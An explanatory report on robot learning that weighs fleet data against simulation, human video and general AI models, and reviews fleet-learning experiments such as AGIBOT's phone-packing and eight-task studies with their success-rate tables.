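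According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for relying on data. Rus accepted that equations work well for tasks engineers can model, but said engineers can't model tasks like folding laundry or working safely beside a person. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations from several tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways engineers previously had to program. If this happens widely, each new task could need less data of its own.

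Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL answered that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce and tasks vary without limit. She said that more data without an underlying structure could produce a brittle robot. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail, a risk that matters most where a failure could injure someone. Frank Park of Seoul National University wanted to build principles of motion and force into robots so that they would not have to discover them. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured a mixture of data and built-in principles, and described robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics model could have predicted.

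Criticism of the data-driven approach does not necessarily imply slow progress. A robot that already has a good model of how objects move might need far fewer than 876 million hours of data, and a small fleet could be enough. Support for the approach does not imply fast progress either. Tedrake said that solving robotics "may take decades" and would probably need both approaches. Another newsletter post, It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, favors data but predicts success only "eventually", because someone still has to find and select the right recordings.

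### Data that robots do not record

Tedrake also said that robots need force and touch sensors. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, expects that today's humanoids will never become dexterous, partly because they lack force and touch data. More hours of data would not help, because a fleet without touch sensors records no touch data, however large it grows.

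Robot companies hope to repeat the success of models that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large datasets. In each case, Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, engineers first used knowledge of human hearing, vision or language to put the signal into a suitable form. They could do so because people had long known how to record sounds, pictures and words and reproduce them elsewhere, but nobody has developed an equivalent technology for touch.

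Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Tesla and Figure, which train humanoids on video of people at work, are collecting the wrong data. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Like Goldberg, he has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

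Goldberg, who otherwise shares much of Brooks's scepticism, gives the best reply. In The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025), he points out that surgeons operated for years through robotic instruments that gave them no sense of touch. They could still stitch wounds and remove an appendix because they judged the forces by watching the tissue deform. Cameras can therefore supply enough information for some very delicate work. But surgeons have spent a lifetime learning how the look of an object relates to its feel, and Goldberg concedes that teaching a robot to interpret images in this way is also extremely difficult.

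The woman in the match experiment did light the match, which weakens the experiment as evidence for Brooks's argument. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, though, so her success does not show that vision alone would have been enough. The phone-packing robots provide more direct evidence, since their policy became highly reliable without any touch readings. Brooks could fairly answer that placing a phone in a box with a two-fingered gripper is much easier than the range of work human hands do. His argument is strongest for tasks in which the fingers hide the object or a slight slip leads to failure.

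Researchers have begun to record the data he says is missing. RH20T, a dataset that Hao-Shu Fang started in 2021, contains more than 110,000 robot sequences from about 150 tasks, such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables, with readings of force and touch. A commercial fleet could pool such data as it does images, but its owner would first have to fit the robots with touch sensors that survive daily work. Older recordings made without touch sensors could still help the policy recognise a plug and its socket, but the fleet would have to collect new data to teach it how the plug feels when it catches on the edge.

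## The case that simulation, human video and general AI models matter more

Fleet size would matter much less if robots could learn most of what they need to know from sources other than deployed robots. Deployed robots would then refine skills learned elsewhere, and the pace of progress would depend on those other sources. The main candidates are practice in simulation, recordings of people at work, and general AI models, which companies build mostly for writing, programming and office work. None of these requires customers to buy robots first, so they avoid Pathak's chicken-and-egg problem.

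### Practice in simulation

To train a robot in simulation, engineers build a digital copy of it in software that calculates how objects move and collide. They run many copies at once, score each attempt automatically and use reinforcement learning to favour the movements that score well. Then they install the trained policy on a physical robot. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, taught a robot to walk this way and said it had obtained years of simulated experience in a few hours, according to Understanding AI.

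Simulation can produce more data than any fleet. Figure trained the balance controller for Helix 02, a later system, in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. At normal speed, that many environments would take about six months to generate the 876 million hours in Goldberg's estimate. But all those hours would be balance practice and would teach the robot nothing about washing dishes.

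Since no simulator matches the world exactly, engineers vary the simulated conditions, such as the terrain. A policy that copes with thousands of simulated floors has a good chance of coping with a real one. Skild trained a controller for four-legged robots for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could still control a robot after engineers sawed the legs in half.

Walking suits this method well. The simulator mostly has to model stiff feet touching the ground, and the scoring program only has to check whether the robot stayed upright and moved in the right direction. Small errors in the simulation matter less when the controller can correct the robot's balance 1,000 times a second, as Figure's does.

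Handling objects is harder to simulate. Whether a shirt slips out of a gripper depends on friction, how the fabric bends and exactly where the fingers touch it. If the simulator gets the friction wrong, the policy may learn movements that work only in the simulator. In the 2017 hammering experiment, for example, the simulated robot learned an awkward grip that would probably have failed with a real hammer. Developers also have to write a scoring rule for each task, which might give partial credit for touching the hammer, lifting it and reaching the nail. Writing these rules takes a lot of work, and the rules for one task rarely help with another.

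Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome the simulator's errors with variety, generating 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation across 94,200 environments, an average of less than four minutes in each. The resulting policy worked on a physical robot for several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. The team did not attempt cloth, rope, food or tight insertions, which it described as an open challenge. Pathak expects that enough variety will prepare robots for the real world, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that robots already deliver food and move goods around warehouses commercially, but most tasks that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory.

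### Simulations of real places

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder (2026) predicts that the decisive stage of robot training will still happen in simulation, because he expects robots to develop as language models did. Developers first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of text, which made them fluent but prone to confident mistakes. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in areas such as maths and coding and receives a score. Vedder credits this second stage with making the models reliable.

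Robot developers are still working on imitation, with far less data, and they use human interventions to fix the failures that remain. Vedder thinks this approach cannot last, because people would have to correct the robot on every new task until it became reliable. He would instead have developers record a real place, such as a kitchen, rebuild it in a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there and then put it back on physical robots.

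The simulated rooms would at least resemble rooms that robots enter, but a recording of a kitchen captures the shapes and positions of objects much better than how slippery a wet plate is or how a dishcloth folds. The comparison with language models is also weakest for these physical properties. Language models train on the same kind of maths problems they are later given, whereas a simulated dishcloth only approximates a real one. Vedder is highly confident in the plan, but he also calls it the field's last research agenda, and researchers have yet to make it work.

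### Recordings of people

People already do the tasks that robots need to learn, and recording them does not require a robot. The simplest method is to put a camera on someone's head. In May 2026, the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free. Its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and Shift planned to sell the recordings to robotics companies.

Figure collects similar video through an app. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that the app has more than 44,000 active contributors a week and processes 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it would take in about 43,000 hours a day, more than four times what Generalist was adding in a week in late 2025. Every 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks and 116 environments, far more variety than a parcel-sorting fleet could record.

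Developers then have to convert human movements into robot movements. Typically, software estimates where a person's wrists and fingers are in each frame, finds the corresponding position for the robot's hand and calculates the joint angles needed to reach it. *Humanoid Policy ~ Human Policy* trains a model on human recordings and a smaller amount of robot data. The model uses one format for both kinds of movement and treats a person as another type of robot body.

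Human video lacks the force and touch data that Brooks considers essential, and objects often hide the fingers from view. A human hand can also make movements that a gripper cannot copy. People rarely make the same mistakes as robots, so the recordings contain few recoveries that a robot could learn from.

Gloves and exoskeletons reduce these losses by making people move more like the robot. Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, uses gloves with the same shape and sensor layout as the hands of its home robot, Memo. The gloves cost about $200 to make, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). *Humanoid Manipulation Interface* (2026) extends recording without a robot to whole-body tasks, such as squatting to pick up a bottle, and reports 70 per cent success with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. But people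 have to wear or carry special equipment, whereas a head camera can record an ordinary working day.

The best recent evidence that human recordings help robots comes from Figure's Helix 2.5, announced in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that had contributed no training data. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the model pretrained on Figure's recordings of people completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model without that pretraining. Figure kept the task-specific training the same for both models, so the recordings probably explain the difference. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cautions that the results come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

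The comparison model had no pretraining, so the result does not show that human recordings work better than an equal amount of robot data. The robots had also practised all three chores elsewhere. The test therefore measured transfer to new homes and objects, and it gives little evidence of whether a robot could do a chore it had never practised.

Researchers disagree about how much robot data this approach still needs. In an experiment by Physical Intelligence, a model could make good use of human video only after pretraining on plentiful and varied robot data. The model represented human and robot movements very differently after little robot pretraining, but similarly after more. *Ψ₀*, which introduces an open humanoid model, reports better results from pretraining first on high-quality head-camera video and then training on humanoid data than from starting with mixed data from many kinds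 of robot. If Physical Intelligence is right, human video will become more valuable as robot data grows. But paid operators could collect that robot data, so the experiment does not show that developers need a deployed fleet.

### General AI models that direct robots

A general AI model may be able to control a robot without anyone training a policy for the task. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but it needed separate robot software to carry them out. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can also specify exact positions for a gripper, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. In one demonstration, it used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture.

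In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University's Movement Lab had Astra direct a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen new to both. Humanoids often have three layers of control: a general model that reasons about the task, a vision-language-action model that chooses movements, and a fast controller that carries them out. *HomeBody* removed the middle layer, and Astra instead chose among five ready-made skills: picking up an object, placing it, opening a drawer, taking something out of a drawer and walking to a location.

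The robot first explored the kitchen, with Astra directing where it looked. Astra then built a three-dimensional copy of the room in a simulator as a record of where things were. In the first task, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the second, a person asked for medicine without saying where it was. Astra found the right drawer in its stored images. The robot opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the person the medicine and used its left hand to throw away a carton.

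Two tasks in one laboratory kitchen are too few to estimate how often the system would succeed elsewhere. Astra needed no training data from that kitchen, but it could use only the skills engineers had already built, and those did not include wiping a counter or folding a towel. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the robot stood still while Astra was processing, that its finger motors overheated during longer use and that part of the drawer video runs at 14 times normal speed. The copy of the kitchen is still encouraging for Vedder's plan because a general model did much of the work of rebuilding a real room in simulation. However, Huh and colleagues did not use the copy to train the robot's movements.

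Robocurve, a non-profit, connected Astra to two physical robot arms. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts at a harder task, according to Berliner Zeitung.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) covers 12 benchmarks and eight physical robot set-ups. Where a benchmark supplied demonstrations, Astra used them beforehand to prepare notes and short programs, while the model's parameters stayed fixed. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 81.9 per cent of attempts when researchers allowed ten times the usual number of movements. This was about three times its success rate under the normal limit, because Astra could often detect a failed movement and try again. Safety and mechanical limits left physical robots much less room to retry, and they still struggled with soft objects, precise contact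 and long tasks. The notes also helped much less when a task differed from the demonstrations.

General models are improving quickly, however. The research firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid in November 2026. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms.

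Speed and cost may be easier to improve than grasping. Robocurve gave Astra new controls that let it change the speed of the arms and send several commands at once. The median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to four, though a person could do it in seconds. The AI processing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72, and all ten attempts succeeded, compared with five of ten before.

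If this approach succeeds, a better general model could improve every robot that uses it, and a company with a large fleet would have less of an advantage. But general models may not replace robot data entirely. In the 12-benchmark study, Astra did substantially better when it reviewed movements proposed by π0.5, a policy trained on robot data, than when it worked alone. Vedder also says OpenAI pretrained Astra partly on teleoperation data and head-camera video. If so, Astra's success results partly from the data collection that general models might seem to make unnecessary.

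### Wang Xingxing's forecast

Wang Xingxing, Unitree's chief executive, thinks a coming general model might solve the problem. On 20 August 2026, two weeks before Astra's release, he said robotics would have a "ChatGPT moment" when robots could complete about 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of unfamiliar environments, following only voice or text instructions. He said this would take two to three years under ideal conditions, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026). Reuters' *Humanoid robots nearing ChatGPT moment as physical AI advances* adds that he expected a major leap in robot software within five to ten years at the latest.

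On 12 October, Wang told an industry fair in Shanghai that the tipping point would come within one to two years. Feng, in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*, reports that Wang expected GPT-7 to overcome the current obstacles in 2027. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* quotes him more cautiously, as saying it was "possible" that such a model could "directly crack" the problem. TechRadar also describes his August estimate as a decade, but ten years was only the upper end of his slower scenario. On 22 October, he gave a range of one to three years, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026).

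His best case therefore became about a year earlier, moving from 2028 or 2029 to 2027 or 2028, but the obstacle he described stayed much the same. In August, he said a robot's hand could almost reach an object but could not correct the last small error without touch. In October, he still called the link between a model's output and the robot's movements a central challenge. A more intelligent model could help a robot plan a grasp but would not supply the missing touch data.

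Wang's earlier forecasts were also too optimistic. In an April 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, he predicted a large AI model for general-purpose robots by the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said Unitree was holding back large-scale deployment because its robots were not yet efficient or general enough. He also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since a better general model from another company would make Unitree's robots more useful.

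Meeting his yardstick would be a great advance, but it would fall short of broad physical competence. A robot could meet it by completing 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of places and no tasks elsewhere, which would be only 64 per cent of tasks overall (0.8 × 0.8).

### What deployment would still add

Supporters of fleet learning can accept most of this evidence. They reply that simulation, human video and general models provide a starting policy, while deployment reveals the rare failures that nobody thought to simulate or film, such as Hausman's badly perforated cardboard. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives other examples. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost any surface until an unusually high-friction carpet tripped it. Fetch Robotics assumed in its warehouse simulation that workers would always go to the nearest robot, but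 real workers did not, so the system performed very differently in practice.

These examples show that developers need to test robots outside the laboratory, but they may not need a huge fleet to do it. Fauna's engineers responded to the carpet problem by buying a lot of carpets. If developers can recreate each new failure in simulation, they can train the policy there and use the fleet mainly to find failures. A larger fleet would still find them sooner. At ten hours a day, 1,000 robots would encounter a failure that happens once in 100,000 robot-hours about every ten days, whereas ten robots would take nearly three years.

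Sunday Robotics' results offer some support to both sides. By the company's own count, its robot folded laundry in unfamiliar homes with 99.1 per cent success. The robot learned basic skills from glove recordings, and then a fleet of robots improved the policy by learning from mistakes. But Sunday ran that fleet itself, and chief executive Tony Zhao says the robot's performance in the office transferred "almost perfectly" to other places, according to News Anyway. This suggests that robots need practice, but that a company may be able to provide enough of it before it has many customers.

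A controlled experiment could settle much of the disagreement. A developer could take three copies of one pretrained policy and spend the same amount on improving each, using deployment data for the first, human recordings for the second and simulated practice for the third. It would then test all three on familiar tasks and new tasks in new homes. If deployment data reduced errors on familiar tasks but helped no more than the alternatives on new ones, fleets would be refining existing skills while other sources determined the pace of progress. Figure's Helix 2.5 test compared models trained with and without human recordings, but did not include one trained on extra deployment data.

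Competition between companies will also provide evidence. Large fleets would look much less important if a company with only a few robots achieved high reliability on unfamiliar tasks at a useful speed. If new general models kept failing to grasp dishes and laundry while companies with large working fleets succeeded, the case for fleet learning would be much stronger.

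## What experiments with shared learning have shown

Google showed in 2016 that robots can learn a single skill from pooled experience, and by 2026 fleets were improving policies for brewing tea and packing phones. The recent experiments give better evidence of how much pooled experience helps, how many robots are needed and how much the process still depends on people.

### Google's fleets, 2016 to 2023

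In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues had up to 14 robot arms reach into bins of objects about 800,000 times over two months. They used the pooled attempts to train one network to predict whether a movement would end in a grasp, and the arms then chose movements that the network predicted were likely to succeed. In tests, the arms missed about one grasp in five. Each robot could check whether its gripper held something and then drop the object back in the bin, so people had little to do besides change the objects.

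*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to robotic grasping. Seven robots made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. The resulting policy grasped unfamiliar objects in 96 per cent of attempts, compared with 78 per cent for an earlier method from 2016.

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) covered far more tasks but relied on human demonstrations. Over 17 months, operators steered 13 robots through about 130,000 recorded episodes, covering more than 700 instructions. The policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time on instructions it had trained on and 76 per cent on new ones.

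Google also tried a fleet outside the laboratory. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 robots that spent two years learning to sort rubbish into recycling, compost and landfill bins. The final policy sorted about 84 per cent of objects correctly, and in three office buildings the robots cut contamination in the bins by 40 to 50 per cent by weight. The robots gained little of their experience in the offices, where they made 32,500 attempts, compared with about 540,000 at practice stations.

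Each of these projects took at least two months, while the fleets of 2026 needed hours because they started from vision-language-action models that could already do part of the task.

### How the 96-robot fleet learned from its failures

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, published in October 2026 by the team behind the phone-packing robots, describes an approach called Collective Experience Learning. For each failure, the software searches a shared store of successes for the closest matches and trains the policy on them more often.

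The software never trains on the movements in a failed attempt, because they don't show what the robot should have done. In one case, a robot's left arm kept adjusting the angle of a box lid until the lid toppled. The search found attempts in which other lids had gone on correctly.

The software compares moments by their camera images and the robot's joint positions. A frozen copy of the policy's vision model reduces each image to a four-by-four grid of features, and the software scales the visual and joint measurements so that neither dominates. The clip from the failed attempt stops a third of a second before the recorded end, since the last frames may show only the aftermath. The software compares this clip with every stretch of every stored success, allowing the successful robot to take up to twice as long over the same movement. It then extends each match by one second at both ends.

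Every one-second sequence of movements in the store has a weight w, which sets how often training uses it. After each search, the software changes the weight to

w′ = 0.88w + m,

where m is the share of the sequence that the search results cover. A new sequence starts at 0.5. If a search result covers all of it, the weight rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44, and if no result covers it, the weight falls to 0.44. A sequence that matched every failure would level off at about 8.3, nearly 17 times its starting weight. When the policy stops making a particular mistake, searches stop finding the matching successes and their weights fade.

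The paper includes a simple model of why this should help. If a job has K independent stages and stage k fails with probability φₖ, the whole job succeeds with probability

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φ_K).

In this model, the benefit of imitating a success at stage k is proportional to φₖ². The benefit is therefore 16 times as large for a stage that fails 20 per cent of the time as for one that fails 5 per cent of the time. The model assumes that the search favours the stages that fail most and that learning one stage never disturbs another, but these assumptions may not hold for a single neural network.

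Experiments with 16 phone-packing robots give more direct evidence. The policy started with a success rate of 79.2 per cent, and the full method raised it to 86.7 per cent. When the team turned off the search and had the policy imitate all successes equally, it reached only 64.2 per cent, so training on the fleet's successes without selecting among them made the policy worse than it was at the start.

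Other details mattered nearly as much. The success rate fell to 57.5 per cent when the team left out the extra second on either side of each match, and to 75 per cent when it sent new versions of the policy to the robots five times as often. Four of the six changes the team tried left the policy worse than it was before the fleet started practising. So a company that pools its robots' experience can't count on improvement unless it also finds a good way to use the data.

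### What the fleets achieved

The team trained a separate policy for each of five tasks and tested each policy 120 times, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. The table's last column gives the average for six people who steered the same kind of robot through the tasks.

| Task | Robots in the final stage | Success after demonstrations (%) | After human corrections (%) | After fleet experience (%) | Human operators (%) |
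|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 16 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Clothes folding | 16 | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Phone charging | 16 | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Stool assembly | 32 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Phone packaging | 96 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 75.0 |
| Mean | | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 | 80.7 |

Human corrections accounted for 45 of the 61 percentage points gained in the success rate. The fleet's own experience then cut the policies' average failure rate from 19 per cent to 2.7 per cent. That reduction could allow a factory robot to work mostly alone instead of needing constant attention.

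The policies also did better than the average operator on every task, even though they had first learned from people. But operators varied a lot, from one who packed the phone correctly in five of 20 attempts to two who managed 19, close to the policy's success rate. Steering a robot is also harder than using one's own hands, so the comparison doesn't show that the robots pack phones better than factory workers.

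The team repeated the phone-packing experiment with fleets of different sizes, each starting from the policy that succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time.

| Robots | Success after fleet experience (%) | Failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8 | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8 | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7 | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5 | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0 | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3 | 2 |

When the number of robots increased from 16 to 96, experience grew about sixfold and failures fell eightfold. The gain from 64 to 96 robots is much less certain than the overall trend because it is based on a difference of four trials in 120.

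With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it began. The same happened with the smallest fleet on each of the other tasks, although for flowers and clothes the drop was only two or three successes in 120 trials. The team suggests that a small fleet's successes are too few and too similar to match the range of failures it meets. Another possible cause is that the final stage used none of the earlier demonstrations or corrections. A policy trained only on a small fleet's recent successes might lose what it had learned from people. AGIBOT's *SOP* system avoids this problem by mixing old data with new.

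A single robot achieved almost the same success rate as the fleet of 16 when it received frequent human corrections. The team trained it with a reinforcement learning method called RLT, which leaves the original policy unchanged and learns small adjustments to its movements. After about 40 complete episodes, the robot packed phones with 85 per cent success. The fleet needed no expert corrections at that stage of its training, but it made many more attempts. Nobody tested how well RLT would do with more practice or more robots.

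### More robots or more data

The fleet-size experiment gave every robot the same amount of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much experience as 16. The experiment therefore can't show whether the policy improved because the data came from more robots or because there was more of it. A fairer comparison would let 16 robots practise for six days and 96 for one. If the two policies did equally well, a larger fleet would save calendar time, but the variety among its robots would not improve the policy.

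The correction stage offers some evidence that variety matters. Training on corrections from only one robot lowered success from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent on phone charging and from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent on stool assembly. With corrections from four robots, success reached 59.2 and 80 per cent respectively. Too little data would not by itself explain why the policy did much worse with one robot's corrections than with none. The researchers suspect that the policy adapted to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, and then failed on other robots.

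Adding robots eventually stopped improving the results of this stage. Eight robots did no better than four at phone charging, and success at stool assembly fell from 80 per cent with eight robots to 63.3 per cent with 16. One possible reason is that people can't watch and correct so many robots well. The team wanted to learn from experience that the robots produce without expert corrections because it avoids this limit.

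All the robots in the study were the same model, and the two test robots performed the same tasks as the training fleet, so the tests show only that a policy can work despite slight differences in motors and calibration. AGIBOT, which makes the robots, took part in the research, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Faults, labels and resets

Large fleets have practical problems that a laboratory with one robot rarely meets. During the working day with 96 robots, the team recorded 30 faults on 22 of them. Most came from computer or network problems, and the rest from faulty hardware or robots that were not ready to start. A fault occurred about every 22 minutes, but the fleet lost only 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3 per cent.

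The loss was small because each robot worked at its own pace and the software restarted only the one that failed. The team used the day's records to estimate how many episodes other designs would have lost. If every policy update had waited for all the robots to finish an episode, the fleet would have collected only a third as many episodes. Stopping the whole fleet for five minutes after every fault would have lost 14 per cent of them. That loss grows with the fleet, since faults happen more often and each one stops more robots. In the team's model, a fleet of 1,024 robots run this way would spend more than 70 per cent of its time stopped. Restarting robots individually should keep the loss near 1.3 per cent at any fleet size, provided that each robot doesn't break down more often in a larger fleet.

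Waiting for people caused more delay than faults did. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were attempting the task at any moment, so attempts took up roughly 450 of the 660 robot-hours. Most of the other robots were presumably waiting for someone to mark the result or reset the table. The fleet completed 24 episodes a minute, so people had to mark a result and reset a table about every two and a half seconds, and this work grows with the number of robots.

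Google's grasping robots avoided this problem because it is easy to check whether a gripper is holding an object, and an object dropped in a bin is ready for the next attempt. A closed phone box has to be opened and emptied, and its contents returned to their racks, before the next attempt can begin.

### One policy for eight tasks

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a test of whether one policy could improve at several tasks at once. Sixteen AGIBOT robots worked on eight tasks. Four robots restocked groceries, which included returning misplaced items, opening a freezer and handling cartons in a cooler. The other 12 worked in groups of three to brew Gongfu tea, make fruit juice, mix a cocktail or pack shoes into a box. These longer tasks took three to five minutes each.

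The team started with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model and trained it on 337 hours of human demonstrations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a larger, 652-hour dataset that also included successes and failures from earlier policies and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. After this offline stage, the fleet practised for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of new experience. People still intervened when a robot needed correction.

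The robot receives a reward of 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no reward along the way. If it spills tea in the fourth minute because it gripped the pot badly in the first, training has to link the failure to the grip. The system uses a value function called a critic, which assigns a score Q(s, a) to each possible movement a in situation s. The score estimates how likely the movement is to lead to eventual success.

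A second model looks at the movements recorded in similar situations and estimates how their scores are spread. During an attempt, the system trains the critic towards the target

Q(s, a) ≈ γ × q(s′),

where s′ is the situation about one second later, q(s′) is a high point in the spread of scores there, and γ is a number just below 1. At the end of an attempt, the actual result replaces this estimate. Repeated training passes the result back, one second at a time, to the movements that led to it.

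Suppose eight of ten recorded ways of gripping the teapot score 0.2 and the other two score 0.9. The average is 0.34, which would make the situation look poor even though a good grip is available. In the online stage, the system would use the score about 87 per cent of the way up the ranking, which is 0.9. It chooses a lower point in the ranking when the scores are widely spread, because a high score is then more likely to be a mistake. On the four long tasks, this method scored an average of 91 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for a version that learned a single value for each situation.

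The critic can then improve the policy. A policy of this type produces a movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in several steps. The critic shows which small change to the finished movement would raise its score, but sending that signal back through all the steps is slow and unstable. Wang and colleagues use a technique called adjoint matching to turn the signal into a separate correction for each step. The aim is a new policy π* that satisfies

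π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where π₀ is the policy trained on demonstrations and λ controls how far the new one may depart from it. The team set λ to 2. If one movement scores 0.5 higher than another, its likelihood relative to the other rises by a factor of about 1.3. Good movements become more common, but the policy remains close to what people taught it.

This approach makes fuller use of failures than the phone-packing method, which uses them only to search. In a blog post about the work, Wang and colleagues say that partial progress and recoveries are also useful, although imitation learning struggles to use them. When a robot nearly finishes the tea task, the critic can learn from the attempt that the early movements were sound.

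The table compares the results with those of other training methods on the same tasks. "Corrections" means imitation learning from human interventions and successful attempts, and "π*0.6 method" is the team's adaptation of the approach by Amin and colleagues.

| Task | Demonstrations only (%) | Corrections (%) | π*0.6 method (%) | Offline stage (%) | After fleet practice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
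| Restocking shelves | 70 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Returning misplaced items | 88 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Restocking a freezer | 83 | 92 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| Restocking an open cooler | 95 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 98 |
| Gongfu tea | 64 | 60 | 84 | 72 | 89 |
| Fruit juice | 66 | 66 | 82 | 74 | 90 |
| Cocktail | 70 | 76 | 71 | 83 | 93 |
| Packing shoes | 70 | 90 | 70 | 86 | 92 |
| Mean | 76 | 85 | 85 | 88 | 95 |

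A single policy improved on all eight tasks, so learning to make juice did not stop it from learning to restock shelves. This is an important advance on the 96-robot study, which needed a new policy for each task. The long tasks gained most from fleet practice, rising from 79 to 91 per cent on average, and the robots finished them about 24 seconds faster than with the policy trained only on demonstrations. The grocery tasks had little room to improve.

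The average of 95 per cent overstates how often the robots finished a job. Evaluators counted complete successes on the grocery tasks, but on the long tasks they gave each step one point for a clean success, half a point for a flawed or repeated one, and zero for a failure. An eight-step attempt to make tea that failed only at the last step would still score 87.5 per cent.

The fleet's new experience accounts for less than half of the total improvement. Reinforcement learning on the older recordings had already raised the mean from 76 to 88 per cent before the fleet began practising. Those recordings also included about 316 hours of earlier attempts and exploration that the other methods did not train on, so the method's better results may come partly from the extra data.

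Wang and colleagues showed that a policy can improve from the pooled experience of 16 robots. They did not vary the number of robots, so four robots working for 16 hours might have done just as well. The system moved data quickly enough for a fleet to learn during a working day. In a separate eight-hour run, a new episode typically became available for training 41 seconds after it ended, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach the robots.

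### Earlier results from AGIBOT and Physical Intelligence

The eight-task experiment built on *SOP*, which AGIBOT described in January 2026, but used a different learning method. The *SOP* experiments used human interventions and a single policy for several tasks. They also tested speed more directly than the later studies by measuring how long fleets of different sizes took to reach the same success rate. The largest fleet in that comparison had only four robots.

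Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6*, from November 2025, relies on repeated rounds of practice and retraining. Amin and colleagues report that the method made the robots faster and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. They did not measure the effect of fleet size.

The method did less well when others tried it. In the phone-packing study, it fell from 79.2 per cent to 75 per cent. But that team ran only one round of practice and replaced Physical Intelligence's broadly trained value function with a smaller one for each task. It also collected 458 new attempts for this method, compared with the 9,834 episodes it collected with 96 robots for its own method. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method would make better use of the same fleet.

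### Testing variety in simulation

Running hundreds of tasks on physical robots would be expensive, so Korniak and colleagues imitated a fleet in simulation. In their November 2026 study, a simulated robot picked up household objects such as forks, bowls and bottles in different rooms. The researchers trained the model π0.5 on between one and 144 combinations of object and room. Each round of training used 20 attempts per combination, so ten rounds on the full set took 28,800 attempts.

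They compared imitation of the policy's own successes with two methods that use a critic. One lets the policy propose 32 movements and picks the one the critic scores highest. The other retrains the policy to produce movements that the critic scores highly, much as Wang and colleagues do. This second method did best overall. When the policy trained on several tasks at once, its success rate on the practised tasks was 43 to 50 percentage points higher with this method than with imitation.

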